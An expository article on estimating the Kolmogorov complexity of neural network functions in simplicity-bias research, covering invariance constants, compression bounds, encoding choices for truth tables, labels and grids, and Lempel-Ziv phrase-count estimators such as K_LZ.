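# Estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of neural network outputs with Lempel-Ziv and compression

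## Kolmogorov complexity and what compression can say about it

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs that depends on its weights, which are numbers set at random or by training. Researchers who study why networks do well on inputs outside their training data often want to know whether this function is simple. Several groups have argued that networks compute simple functions far more often than chance would predict, a tendency they call simplicity bias. Testing this claim requires a measure of simplicity.

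In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) worked with a network that takes seven binary digits as input and outputs one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so the network's 128 outputs, written in a fixed order, identify its function completely. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. When they trained on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions fitted every training example, and a function picked at random from those did no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. Networks with a strong simplicity bias did much better, provided the target function was simple. The ideal measure of a function's simplicity is the Kolmogorov complexity of its 128-bit string, but no algorithm computes it, so they used a computable estimator instead.

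### Programs and their lengths

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. The program runs on a fixed universal computer U, a machine that can imitate any other computer when it has a description of that computer:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s, as Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The definition sets no limit on running time, so a ten-line program that runs for a billion years before it prints x counts as a short description of x.

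A program that prints 128 zeros needs an instruction to repeat a symbol, the symbol itself and the number 128. Printing a million zeros requires only a larger number. For a string of 128 coin tosses, very likely no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes 128 bits plus a print instruction. Strings with other patterns fall in between. For example, 01 repeated 64 times takes a slightly longer program than 128 zeros.

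Conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an extra input, i.e. the shortest p with U(p, y) = x. If y is the coin-toss string and x is y with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is tiny even though K(x) is large, because "flip every bit" is a short program. If x differs from y in a single place, the program only has to give its position, and seven bits are enough to pick one position out of 128. If y is a second, independent run of tosses, it doesn't help. The condition can also be the length of the string. Bédard points out that even a row of n zeros can have high complexity if n is a complicated number, and this part of the complexity has nothing to do with the string's contents. This doesn't matter for functions of seven binary inputs, because every string has length 128 and stating the length takes the same number of bits for all of them.

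Theorists use two versions of the definition. In the version that most textbooks write as K, programs must be self-delimiting, so that the machine can detect where a program ends from the program alone. The older "plain" version does not have this requirement. For a string of n bits, the two values differ by at most a term of order log n.

### The additive constant at 128 bits

The definition depends on the choice of U, since a different computer may have a shorter program for the same string. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string, the two complexities differ by at most c. The proof places an interpreter for V, written in the language of U, in front of any program for V. The result is a program for U that is longer by exactly the length of the interpreter. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*,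 compares this construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the constant as the length of a LISP program that interprets the other machine.

An interpreter of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but it matters a great deal for a string of 128 bits. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, worked out the constants for two very small universal computers, one built on the lambda calculus (a minimal language in which everything is a function) and the other on combinatory logic, a close relative. A string's complexity on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most 130 bits, and the difference in the other direction is at most 617 bits. Both figures are larger than the entire 128-bit string. Because they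 are upper bounds, the two machines may well agree much more closely on most strings, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Tromp's machines are also unusually small. He cites a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose whose description takes 5,495 bits, compared with 210 for the lambda-calculus interpreter.

Explicit constants have the same effect for the LISP machine in *The Limits of Mathematics*, where the complexity of a string is at most twice its length plus 140 bits. A more refined bound is the length, plus the complexity of the length, plus 441 bits. For a 128-bit string, the crude bound is 396 bits and the refined one is at least 569. The refined bound remains looser until strings are more than 300 bits long.

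For any 128-bit string s, we can even build a computer that prints s if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. This computer is universal, and it assigns every string a complexity at most one bit higher than U does. Yet on it s has complexity 1, however irregular s looks. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) states more generally that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large. Two machines can also rank a pair of short strings in opposite orders without violating the theorem. So "this 128-bit string is complex" is strictly a statement about a string and a computer together. Researchers who leave out the computer are assuming that natural choices of computer roughly agree on the strings they care about. This assumption is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to be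 empirical, such as the report by Mingard and colleagues that other complexity measures gave similar results to theirs.

Fewer than 2^k strings have a program shorter than k bits. This bound holds on every computer, with no additive constant. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 programs shorter than k bits, and each outputs at most one string. Designing the machine to favor certain strings cannot avoid the bound, because a short program that outputs one string cannot also output another.

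The counting argument shows that at most one in 1,024 strings of 128 bits (2^118 / 2^128) has a program shorter than 118 bits. The coin-toss string is therefore almost certainly complex, although nobody can be sure of this by looking at a particular run of tosses. The argument also provides a baseline for measuring simplicity bias. If someone draws a hundred million functions of seven inputs uniformly at random, the chance that even one has complexity below 91 bits is under one in a thousand. If a network produces very simple functions after a modest number of random draws, it is doing something that uniform sampling would almost never do.

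### Upper bounds without lower bounds

No algorithm can compute K for every string. The proof is a version of Berry's paradox, which comes from phrases like "the smallest number that no description under twenty syllables picks out". That phrase has nineteen syllables, so it picks out a number that, by definition, no description that short can pick out. Bédard's proof replaces the phrase with a program. Suppose some program M computed K for every string. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, apply M to each, and print the first one whose complexity is greater than some number B. The second program consists of M, some connecting code, and B, which takes about 2 log2 B bits to write down. If M and the connecting code take 10,000 bits, let B be 20,000. The second program is then about 10,030 bits long, but it prints a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print.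 This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

Shen proves the stronger result that if an algorithm outputs a number for each string and never overestimates the string's complexity, its outputs all stay below some fixed limit, however long and irregular the strings are. Similarly, in any sound formal theory, statements of the form "this string has complexity greater than n" can be proved only for n up to some limit. Shen's rough estimate is that this limit is at most 100,000 for the usual theories. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but no proof in formal arithmetic or set theory can establish this.

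Strings of 128 bits lie far below that figure, so the theorem by itself does not rule out proving lower bounds for them. There are finitely many such strings, so some finite table lists all their complexities correctly, but filling in that table is hard. Showing that a string has no program shorter than 100 bits would require accounting for each of the 2^100 − 1 shorter programs, including those that keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

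Approaching K(x) from above is easier, at least in principle. One can run every program for a limited number of steps and keep the shortest one that prints x. As the step limit grows, the shortest length found never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). There is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

A compressor is a quick, crude way of doing the same thing. A lossless compressor turns x into a shorter file E(x), from which a decompressor D recovers x exactly. The decompressor followed by the file is itself a program for x, and so

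K(x) ≤ |E(x)| + |D| + c

where |D| is the length of the decompressor written for U and c covers the cost of joining the pieces. The inequality holds for every lossless code, however it works. An estimator has to be the length of an actual code to inherit the guarantee, though, and a count of phrases or patterns in a string does not become one automatically.

Taken literally, the upper bound from ordinary file-compression software tells us nothing about a 128-bit string. On Tromp's lambda-calculus machine every string has plain complexity at most its length plus 4 bits, so we already have an upper bound of 132 bits without compression. A compressor that shrinks the string to 20 bits improves on this only if its decompressor fits into about 110 bits, and the decompressors in ordinary software are vastly longer. In practice researchers leave out the decompressor's length, |D|, because it is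 the same for every string and so does not affect comparisons between them. This is equivalent to choosing a reference computer that has the decompressor built in. That choice is legitimate, but it means that choosing an estimator at this length is much the same as choosing a computer.

A compressor's failure to shorten a string does not show that the string is complex, because the string may have a regularity that the compressor does not exploit. Tromp gives the first billion digits of π as an example of a long string that contains little information, since a program of a few lines generates them. Yet the digits have passed every statistical test of randomness that has been applied to them, and a compressor that works by finding repetitions saves only what comes from packing decimal digits into bits.

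The counting argument makes some failures of this sort unavoidable. Shen imagines a software company that claims its program compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. The claim must be false, because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own compressed version. A compressor can shorten some strings only by doing worse on others, and its designer chooses which strings to favor.

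A low estimate is good evidence that a network's function is simple, subject to the additive constant. A high estimate is inconclusive because the estimator may have missed a pattern, so a function that looks complex in a plot may be simple.

### Entropy and algorithmic probability

Much of what compressors do well comes from a different theory, Shannon's information theory of 1948. It concerns a source, a random process that emits messages with definite probabilities. The entropy of a source is the sum, over all messages, of p × log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the message. It gives the smallest average number of bits per message that any uniquely decodable code can achieve. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A code that gives the favourite one bit and each of the four outsiders six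 bits needs an average of two bits per race, which equals the entropy, while a fixed-length code needs three.

Entropy is a property of a source, so a single string has no entropy unless a source is specified. *Dynamical systems and computable information* gives the example of the string "pane", which carries a fair amount of information as an English word but much less as an Italian one, because it means "bread" in Italian and is common. K("pane") is the same in both languages. Entropy can be far lower or far higher than the Kolmogorov complexity of a message. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes, a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but each message can have enormous Kolmogorov complexity. Conversely, 128 tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 128 bits, but one possible result is 128 zeros, which has low Kolmogorov complexity.

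In loose usage, the entropy of a string usually means the entropy of a source fitted to it, such as one that emits independent bits with the same share of ones as the string. With that source, a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones has the maximum entropy of 128 bits, the same as a string of 128 coin tosses with 64 ones.

For a source whose probabilities a program can compute, the average Kolmogorov complexity of a message equals the source's entropy up to a constant, which covers the length of the source's description. (In the two-message case that description is long, since it has to include both messages.) *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) adds that this agreement is unsurprising for an ergodic source, roughly one whose long-run statistics show up in any single long output, because the string itself then shows the probabilities.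 This is why entropy-based compressors can be adequate estimators of K on long strings. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, argues that popular Lempel-Ziv compressors measure statistical redundancy and otherwise have little to do with Kolmogorov complexity. He has a stake in the question because he develops rival estimators. He is right that such compressors miss any regularity that leaves no statistical trace, but the code lengths they produce are still valid upper bounds on K.

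A network with random weights is a source in Shannon's sense, since each draw of the weights gives a function f with a well-defined probability P(f). For one special source, the probability of an output is tied to its Kolmogorov complexity. This source is a universal computer running a self-delimiting program whose bits come from coin tosses. Let m(x) be the probability that it outputs x, which is the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that output x. By Levin's coding theorem, m(x) equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor. Equivalently, K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1), where the O(1) term stays within a fixed bound for all strings.

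The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum, which immediately gives one half of the theorem. The harder half is that all the longer programs together increase the sum by at most a constant factor. Zenil illustrates the size of the effect with the first 2,400 digits of π. Someone typing digits at random would produce them with probability 1 in 10^2400, while random programs would produce them far more often because a short program can compute them.

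Several methods use the coding theorem to estimate a string's complexity from how often it comes up. Mingard and colleagues use a bound for networks that takes its form from the same theorem, with P(f) falling exponentially as the estimated complexity of f rises. However, their network is not a universal computer and random weights are not random programs, so the bound needs separate justification.

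## Turning a learned function into a bit string

Every estimator of Kolmogorov complexity works on a string, so researchers first have to represent the network's learned function as a string. Their choice of what to encode and how to encode it affects the estimate as much as their choice of estimator does.

### Weights and behaviour

One could turn a learned function into a bit string by writing down either the network's weights or its input-output behaviour. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term parameter-function map for the map from a setting θ of the weights to the function f that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. A ReLU neuron, for example, adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result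 if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged.

The two strings also have very different lengths. The main network in that paper has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output, which makes 2,001 weights and biases. At 32 bits each, they fill 64,032 bits, while the truth table, the list of outputs for all possible inputs, fills 128. Most of the bits in randomly drawn weights are noise that no program can shorten, but the network may still output 0 for every input, and that truth table is one of the simplest possible strings.

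The complexity of the weights does limit the complexity of the function. A program that contains the weights and a procedure for running the network can print the truth table, so

K(f) ≤ K(θ) + K(architecture) + c

where K(f) is the complexity of the truth table and c is a constant, as in the bound for compressors. The architecture term is small, since Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Weights that compress well therefore guarantee a simple function, but nothing follows from weights that don't compress.

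Some researchers estimate the complexity of the weights, for instance with the block decomposition method (discussed under estimates from small Turing machines). But simplicity bias is a claim about a network's behaviour, and two networks with the same outputs do equally well on new inputs even if their weights differ. The relevant estimates are therefore of the function's complexity.

### Boolean functions

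The bit string for a function of n binary inputs has one bit for each of the 2^n possible inputs, listed in ascending order as binary numbers. Each bit is 1 if the network's output for that input is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't.

With n = 2 the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Take a network with two ReLU neurons and the output

z = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5

The values of z on the four inputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A threshold of zero turns these into the string 0110, which is the truth table of XOR.

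If the threshold is 1 instead of 0, the same network gives 0000, and if it is −1, the network gives 1111. Training a classifier pushes its outputs to one side or the other of a particular threshold, which leaves little freedom to choose a different one. With random weights, the threshold is a convention. If it is 0, the first bit of the string can depend on how the programmer treats ties, because a ReLU network without biases outputs exactly zero when all its inputs are zero.

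The order of the inputs is also a convention, not a property of the function, as Valle Pérez and colleagues note. They expect it to matter little for simple orders such as the numerical one, which the section on input order discusses. The string also omits the network's outputs between the corners of the cube, for example when an input is 0.5, and two networks with identical truth tables can behave differently there.

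Researchers keep the number of inputs, n, small for two reasons. First, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how often random weights give a particular function by sampling up to 10^10 settings of the weights and counting, which works only if functions come up more than once. Second, the string doubles in length with each extra input, from 128 bits at seven inputs to over a million at 20. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs, so the truth table of a classifier for such images would have about 10^236 entries, too many to write out.

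### Labels on a sample of images

For image classifiers, researchers record the network's labels on a fixed list of images. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as the labels that a network gives to the training and test images. With C classes and |T| test images, C^|T| such functions fit the training set perfectly. For ten classes and 1,000 test images, that is 10^1000.

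The bit string describes the function only on the sampled images. Two networks that agree on those images count as the same function, even if they disagree on others, and the same network can give a different string on a different sample. If the sample leaves out the hard cases, a crude rule and a subtle one may produce the same labels.

For label strings, unlike truth tables, it also matters whether the program that prints the string is given the inputs. A very short program can generate a truth table's inputs by counting from 0 to 127, but no comparably short program prints 1,000 photographs. Suppose the photographs show cats and dogs in equal numbers, in random order, and a network labels them all correctly. Its string of labels looks like 1,000 coin tosses, so K(labels) is close to 1,000 bits. A network that labels the photographs at random also produces a string with a complexity of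 about 1,000 bits. The two complexities differ only when the program is given the photographs. It can then print the correct labels by applying a rule for telling cats from dogs, but it still has to contain the full list of random labels. The natural quantity is therefore the conditional complexity K(labels | inputs).

Conditioning on the inputs has a large effect when some labels are wrong. Suppose 250 of 1,000 correct labels are flipped at random. There are about 2^806 ways to choose which 250, so if the rule for the correct labels is short, K(labels | inputs) rises by roughly 800 bits. K(labels) hardly changes because it was already near its maximum. Researchers therefore corrupt labels to vary complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with 10,000 training images from each of three datasets. As they corrupted more labels, the probability that a network with random weights would produce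 those labels fell by many orders of magnitude. Estimating K(labels | inputs) itself requires a code that can use the images while encoding the labels, and sequential predictors provide one.

With more than two classes, the labels also need a binary code. A label from ten classes carries at most log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If each label takes four bits, six of the 16 possible patterns never occur, so a good compressor would save about 17% even on completely random labels, for reasons unrelated to the network. The numbering of the classes is also arbitrary, and it determines which labels share bits.

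Merging the classes into two groups avoids this problem but requires choosing the groups. In their training experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues labelled the first five classes 0 and the rest 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this puts airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one group, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other. Separating vehicles from animals would very likely be a simpler rule.

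### The critical sample ratio on CIFAR-10

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the bias they had seen with seven inputs also appears in larger networks. They took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and labeled them with a four-layer convolutional network at 250 random settings of its weights, which gave 250 labelings. Counting repeats doesn't work for strings this long, so they computed the probability of each labeling by treating the network as a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

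They measured the complexity of their Boolean functions mainly by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the phrases needed to build a string from earlier parts of itself. For the images they used the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of sampled inputs that are critical, meaning that some other input within a distance r gets a different label. For Boolean functions, an input is critical if flipping one of its bits changes the output.

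The likely reason for the change is that images have no natural order. Repeated phrases in a string of 1,000 labels would depend on how the images were shuffled and how many fall into each class, but not on the images themselves. The critical sample ratio doesn't depend on the order, and it uses the inputs because it measures how the network behaves near each one. Mingard and colleagues made the same choice for 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They describe the ratio as an estimate of the density of decision boundaries "that should be appropriate for this problem".

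In the CIFAR-10 experiment, labelings with lower ratios were more probable, and the correlation was strong. This is good evidence that a network with random weights is more likely to compute functions whose labels seldom change between nearby inputs. It is weaker evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, because the ratio is not the length of any description. For example, the function of seven bits that copies its first bit has a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, one of the simplest strings of that length. Yet flipping the first bit always changes the output, so every input is critical and the ratio is 1, its largest possible value.

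Counterexamples like this may be rare among the functions that networks produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the ratio and Lempel-Ziv complexity correlate across the functions of seven binary inputs that they sampled, though the two measures are sensitive to different regularities. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet made such comparisons for MNIST or CIFAR-10. For images, inferring a short description of the labels from few nearby boundaries therefore relies on evidence from seven-input functions.

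The measured ratio also depends on the radius r and on how thoroughly one searches within it. A larger radius makes more inputs critical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so nobody can check every point within the radius.

### Real-valued functions on a grid

Many networks output a real number, and thresholding it would discard most of what they compute. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) evaluate such networks, with random weights, at regularly spaced points between −1 and 1 on every input axis. They choose this range because practitioners usually normalise their data to it. With two inputs, the outputs form a square grid of numbers that can be viewed as a greyscale image.

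They apply three measures of complexity to the picture. One is a Fourier transform, which writes the picture as a sum of waves. The complexity is then the average frequency, with each frequency k weighted by the size a(k) of its wave:

C = Σ k a(k) / Σ a(k)

The second measure replaces the waves with polynomials and averages their order. The third is the size of the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor builds when it is run on the sequence of outputs.

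Networks of ReLU neurons had low complexity on all three measures, with one to six layers and with weights up to ten times the usual size. Their complexity barely varied from one random network to the next. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity for every type of neuron. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals by one another raised complexity, and layer width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network that weights all frequencies equally by design, and its pictures looked like white noise. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular components, not from neural networks as such.

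The three measures correlated closely across the sampled networks, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of any one measure. They need not agree on other functions. For example, sin(50x) has a very short formula but a high frequency, so a Fourier measure would rate it as complex.

A Lempel-Ziv compressor looks for exact repeats, so using one requires rounding the network's outputs to a limited number of levels. The number of levels is one of several choices that affect the measured complexity. For example, the line f(x) = x can be sampled at eight evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. With two levels the sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. With four it is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. With eight it is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, which has no repeats for the compressor to use. The function is the same each time, and a short program can print any of these sequences. With fine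 enough rounding, almost any smooth function that isn't constant looks incompressible to such a compressor.

The range of the levels also matters. If it is fixed in advance, outputs that are all tiny round to the same level. If it is set by each network's smallest and largest outputs, those same outputs may form a varied pattern.

The density of the grid limits how fast a variation the string can capture. A wave that completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring points has the same value at all of them and looks constant, so Teney and colleagues cap the frequencies they measure at the highest the grid can resolve. A denser grid captures faster variation but makes the string longer, so estimates from grids of different sizes are not directly comparable. The number of evaluations also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 64 points per axis, two inputs need 4,096 evaluations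 and six need about 69 billion.

Finally, the square of numbers has to be written as a single line, usually row by row. Horizontal stripes then become long runs of one symbol, while vertical stripes become a short pattern that repeats in every row. This is another effect of input order.

### Text from language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the sequence produces text, and the tokens' ID numbers form a string. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights tend to produce sequences of low complexity. Teney and colleagues build on this finding. They report that transformers, the networks behind current language models, also produce such sequences when their weights are random, and that changes to the architecture change how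 complex the sequences tend to be.

How the program picks tokens has a large effect on the estimate. If it draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, the complexity of the text includes the random draws, so even a very simple model can produce a long, highly complex text. If it always takes the most probable token, the weights, the prompt and the number of tokens determine the whole text. A model that sees only a fixed window of recent tokens must then eventually loop, since there are finitely many possible windows. Low complexity in such a long text is partly due to the picking rule, so a comparison between two models needs the same prompt, length and picking rule for both.

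The encoding also requires a choice of alphabet. In a fixed-length code, each token from a 50,000-token vocabulary takes 16 bits, and the numbering of the tokens is arbitrary. Converting the tokens to text first lets the compressor exploit regularities in spelling, which come from the vocabulary even when the network's weights are random.

Either way, one generated text is a single entry in a truth table, the model's output for one prompt. Describing the function takes many prompts. The answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, form a string of 1,000 bits, and the quantity of interest is K(answers | questions). As with images, the result depends on the sample of questions and on how one turns the model's probabilities into a yes or a no.

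### A string for a hybrid quantum model

Another way to get a string from a large model is to modify it to compute a Boolean function. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank many possible transformer designs without training each one. In these designs, quantum circuits replace part of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens.

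One study replaces the model's output layer with one that gives a binary answer. It also switches off masking, which hides later tokens from the model, and dropout, which randomly disables neurons. It then draws all the weights at random, feeds in the 32 possible five-bit inputs in ascending order and records the outputs as a 32-bit string. The string's complexity is its Lempel-Ziv complexity, averaged over reading it forwards and backwards. The study repeats this for 100,000 random settings of the weights, plots the cumulative distribution of the complexities and uses the area under that curve as the architecture's simplicity bias.

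Over a fixed range of complexities, this area equals the top of the range minus the average complexity, so ranking designs by area is the same as ranking them by the average simplicity of their strings. Among versions of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the best design had an area of 40.19 and the worst 37.66. The Lempel-Ziv measure adds log2 32 = 5 bits per phrase at this string length, so the gap is about half a phrase per string.

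Even so, the ranking partly predicted accuracy after training. The ten designs with the largest areas reached 47.0% to 47.8% accuracy on test images, and the ten with the smallest reached 44.2% to 45.6%. Across all designs, the rank correlation between area and test accuracy was about 0.63. For a model that writes molecules as text, the correlations with output quality were lower, between 0.41 and 0.44. The area was less useful for choosing among good designs, since a purely classical version with a smaller area than any of the top ten reached 47.5%.

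The 32-bit string comes from a model with random weights and a different output layer from the trained classifier's, run on five-bit inputs unrelated to photographs. Wadhwa and colleagues also write that they chose the input length and the number of draws arbitrarily. The string reflects something about the core of the architecture, and only the correlation with accuracy connects it to the trained network's behavior.

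## Lempel-Ziv complexity

Most studies of simplicity bias in Boolean functions estimate the complexity of a truth table by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a phrase count that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. Repetitive strings have fewer phrases than irregular ones. According to *Empirical entropy in context* (2007), work on this measure led Lempel and Ziv to the compression algorithms LZ77 and LZ78. Several related quantities are now called "Lempel-Ziv complexity", and their values for a 128-bit string can differ by a factor of four or more.

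### The 1976 parsing rule

LZ76, the 1976 rule, cuts a string into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that also occurs starting from an earlier position, plus one more symbol, which makes it the shortest piece not already seen. The string 0001101001000101 splits into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. The last phrase has appeared before because the string ends before another symbol can be added.

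| Phrase | Positions | Longest stretch seen before | Earlier position | Added bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 001 | 2–4 | 00 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5–6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 7–9 | 10 | 5–6 | 0 |
| 1000 | 10–13 | 100 | 7–9 | 0 |
| 101 | 14–16 | 101 | 5–7 | none |

In the second row, the earlier copy of 00 covers positions 1 and 2, while the phrase starts at position 2. The rule allows this overlap. Someone rebuilding the string copies one symbol at a time, so they have already written the symbol at position 2 by the time they need to copy it. Because of the overlap, a long run of one symbol needs very few phrases. A string of 128 zeros has two phrases, a single 0 and then a copy of 127 symbols starting from position 1.

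The last phrase, 101, is unfinished because it already occurs at positions 5 to 7 and the string ends before another symbol can make it new. The count of six includes it.

### From phrases to bits

To rebuild the string, a decoder needs the position to copy from, the number of symbols to copy, and the added symbol for each phrase. The phrase 1000 becomes "copy three bits from position 7, then add 0". In a string of n symbols, the position and the length each take at most log2 n bits. Written in full, each phrase of the 16-bit example would take 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 bits, and the six phrases would take 54.

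The usual estimate counts only log2 n bits per phrase, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 bits. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) justify this product by noting that each phrase can be encoded in O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n. In a long string, the position takes up the largest part of those bits. In a million coin tosses, a position takes 20 bits, but a typical phrase is only about 20 symbols long, so a good code for small numbers can store its length in far fewer bits. The estimate is rougher for a 128-bit string, where a position takes 7 bits and the length and added symbol take perhaps 4 more.

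The phrase count times log2 n therefore only approximates a code length, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound on K(x). This matters less when comparing strings of equal length. If the estimate omits about the same number of bits for every phrase, including them would multiply all the estimates by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

### LZ76, LZ77, LZ78 and LZW

LZ76 produces a number, while the other three methods produce a compressed file. LZ77 uses the same kind of copying as LZ76 and stores the copying instructions. *Dynamical systems and computable information* describes each stored word as a pointer to an earlier part of the input plus a new symbol, and considers the version with an infinite window, in which the pointer can reach back to the beginning of the input. Practical programs usually search only a recent stretch. *Data compression and learning in time sequences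 analysis* notes that LZ77 is the algorithm behind gzip and zip.

LZ78 keeps a numbered list of the phrases it has produced. Each new phrase is the shortest piece not yet on the list, so it consists of a listed phrase plus one symbol, and LZ78 stores the listed phrase's number and the symbol. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (2025) gives the example abbabaabbaaabaa, which splits into a, b, ba, baa, bb, aa, ab, aa. The final aa repeats an earlier phrase because the string ends before the phrase is complete.

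With c phrases on the list, a phrase number takes about log2 c bits, so the leading term of the file's size is c log2 c. *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory* (2024) explains the same term by treating the c distinct phrases as letters of a new alphabet. Each letter appears exactly once, so its observed frequency is 1/c and an ideal code gives it log2 c bits.

LZW, Terry Welch's 1984 variant of LZ78, starts with each individual symbol on its list and stores only numbers. At each step it outputs the number of the longest listed piece that matches the upcoming input, then adds that piece plus the following symbol to the list. The decoder can work out the following symbol from the next piece. LZW needs more pieces than LZ78 on the 16-bit example, but it doesn't use an extra bit per piece to store the added symbol.

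| Method | What a phrase can copy | What it stores per phrase | Size in bits | Pieces of 0001101001000101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ76 | any earlier stretch | nothing | c log2 n, by convention | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 |
| LZ77 | any earlier stretch, often within a window | position, length, next symbol | size of the file | the same six, with an unlimited window |
| LZ78 | one whole earlier phrase | phrase number, next symbol | about c log2 c | 0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000, 101 |
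| LZW | one listed piece | piece number | total length of the numbers | 0, 00, 1, 1, 0, 10, 01, 00, 010, 1 |

LZ78 is slow to exploit a simple pattern because it can copy only whole phrases. It splits 128 zeros into 0, 00, 000 and so on up to 15 zeros, followed by an unfinished phrase of eight. That makes 16 phrases, and 16 × log2 16 = 64 bits. LZ76 splits the same string into two phrases, which gives an estimate of 14 bits. No 128-bit string can have more than 36 LZ78 phrases, because the number of distinct short phrases is limited. The highest possible c log2 c is thus about 186 bits, so even the simplest string scores about a third of the maximum.

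### The estimate K_LZ

The estimate in most simplicity-bias studies comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They designed it for the outputs of maps in general, such as the map from an RNA sequence to its folded shape, and Valle Pérez and colleagues then applied it to truth tables. For a string x of n bits,

K_LZ(x) = log2(n), if x is all zeros or all ones

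K_LZ(x) = log2(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2, otherwise

where N is the number of LZ76 phrases.

The separate rule for constant strings corrects an artefact of LZ76, which gives the one-symbol string 0 a count of one but every longer string of zeros a count of two, because of the unfinished copy at the end. Dingle and colleagues argue that the complexity of a constant string should scale as log2 n, since a program that prints it only has to encode n. For 128 zeros, the rule reduces the estimate from 14 bits to 7.

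One reason to average the forward and backward counts is to get a finer scale, since the two often differ and their mean can be a half-integer. Erturk and colleagues add that the symmetric version suits sequences without a clear direction in time. Truth tables are an example. Reading a truth table backwards lists the outputs from input 1111111 down to 0000000, which is the same as negating every input bit. The function that outputs 1 only for 1111111 has the string of 127 zeros followed by a 1, which splits into two phrases. The function that outputs 1 only for 0000000 has the reversed string, which splits into three. There is no reason to call either function simpler, and both get a mean of 2.5.

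At n = 128, log2 n is 7, so each half-phrase adds 3.5 bits. The scale starts at 7, for the two constant functions. No string scores 10.5 or 14, because a non-constant string cannot have two phrases in both directions. The next value is 17.5, which only four strings have. Two are all zeros except for a 1 at one end, and the other two are the same with zeros and ones swapped. Above that, the values go up in steps of 3.5. The highest value Mingard and colleagues saw among 10^8 random strings was about 179, which corresponds to a mean of 25.5 phrases. Up to that point the scale has at most 48 values for 2^128 functions, so enormous numbers of different functions share a score.

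A few functions of seven inputs show how the scale behaves.

| Function | Truth-table string | Mean phrase count | K_LZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 128 zeros | 2, replaced by 1 | 7 |
| AND of all inputs | 127 zeros, then 1 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
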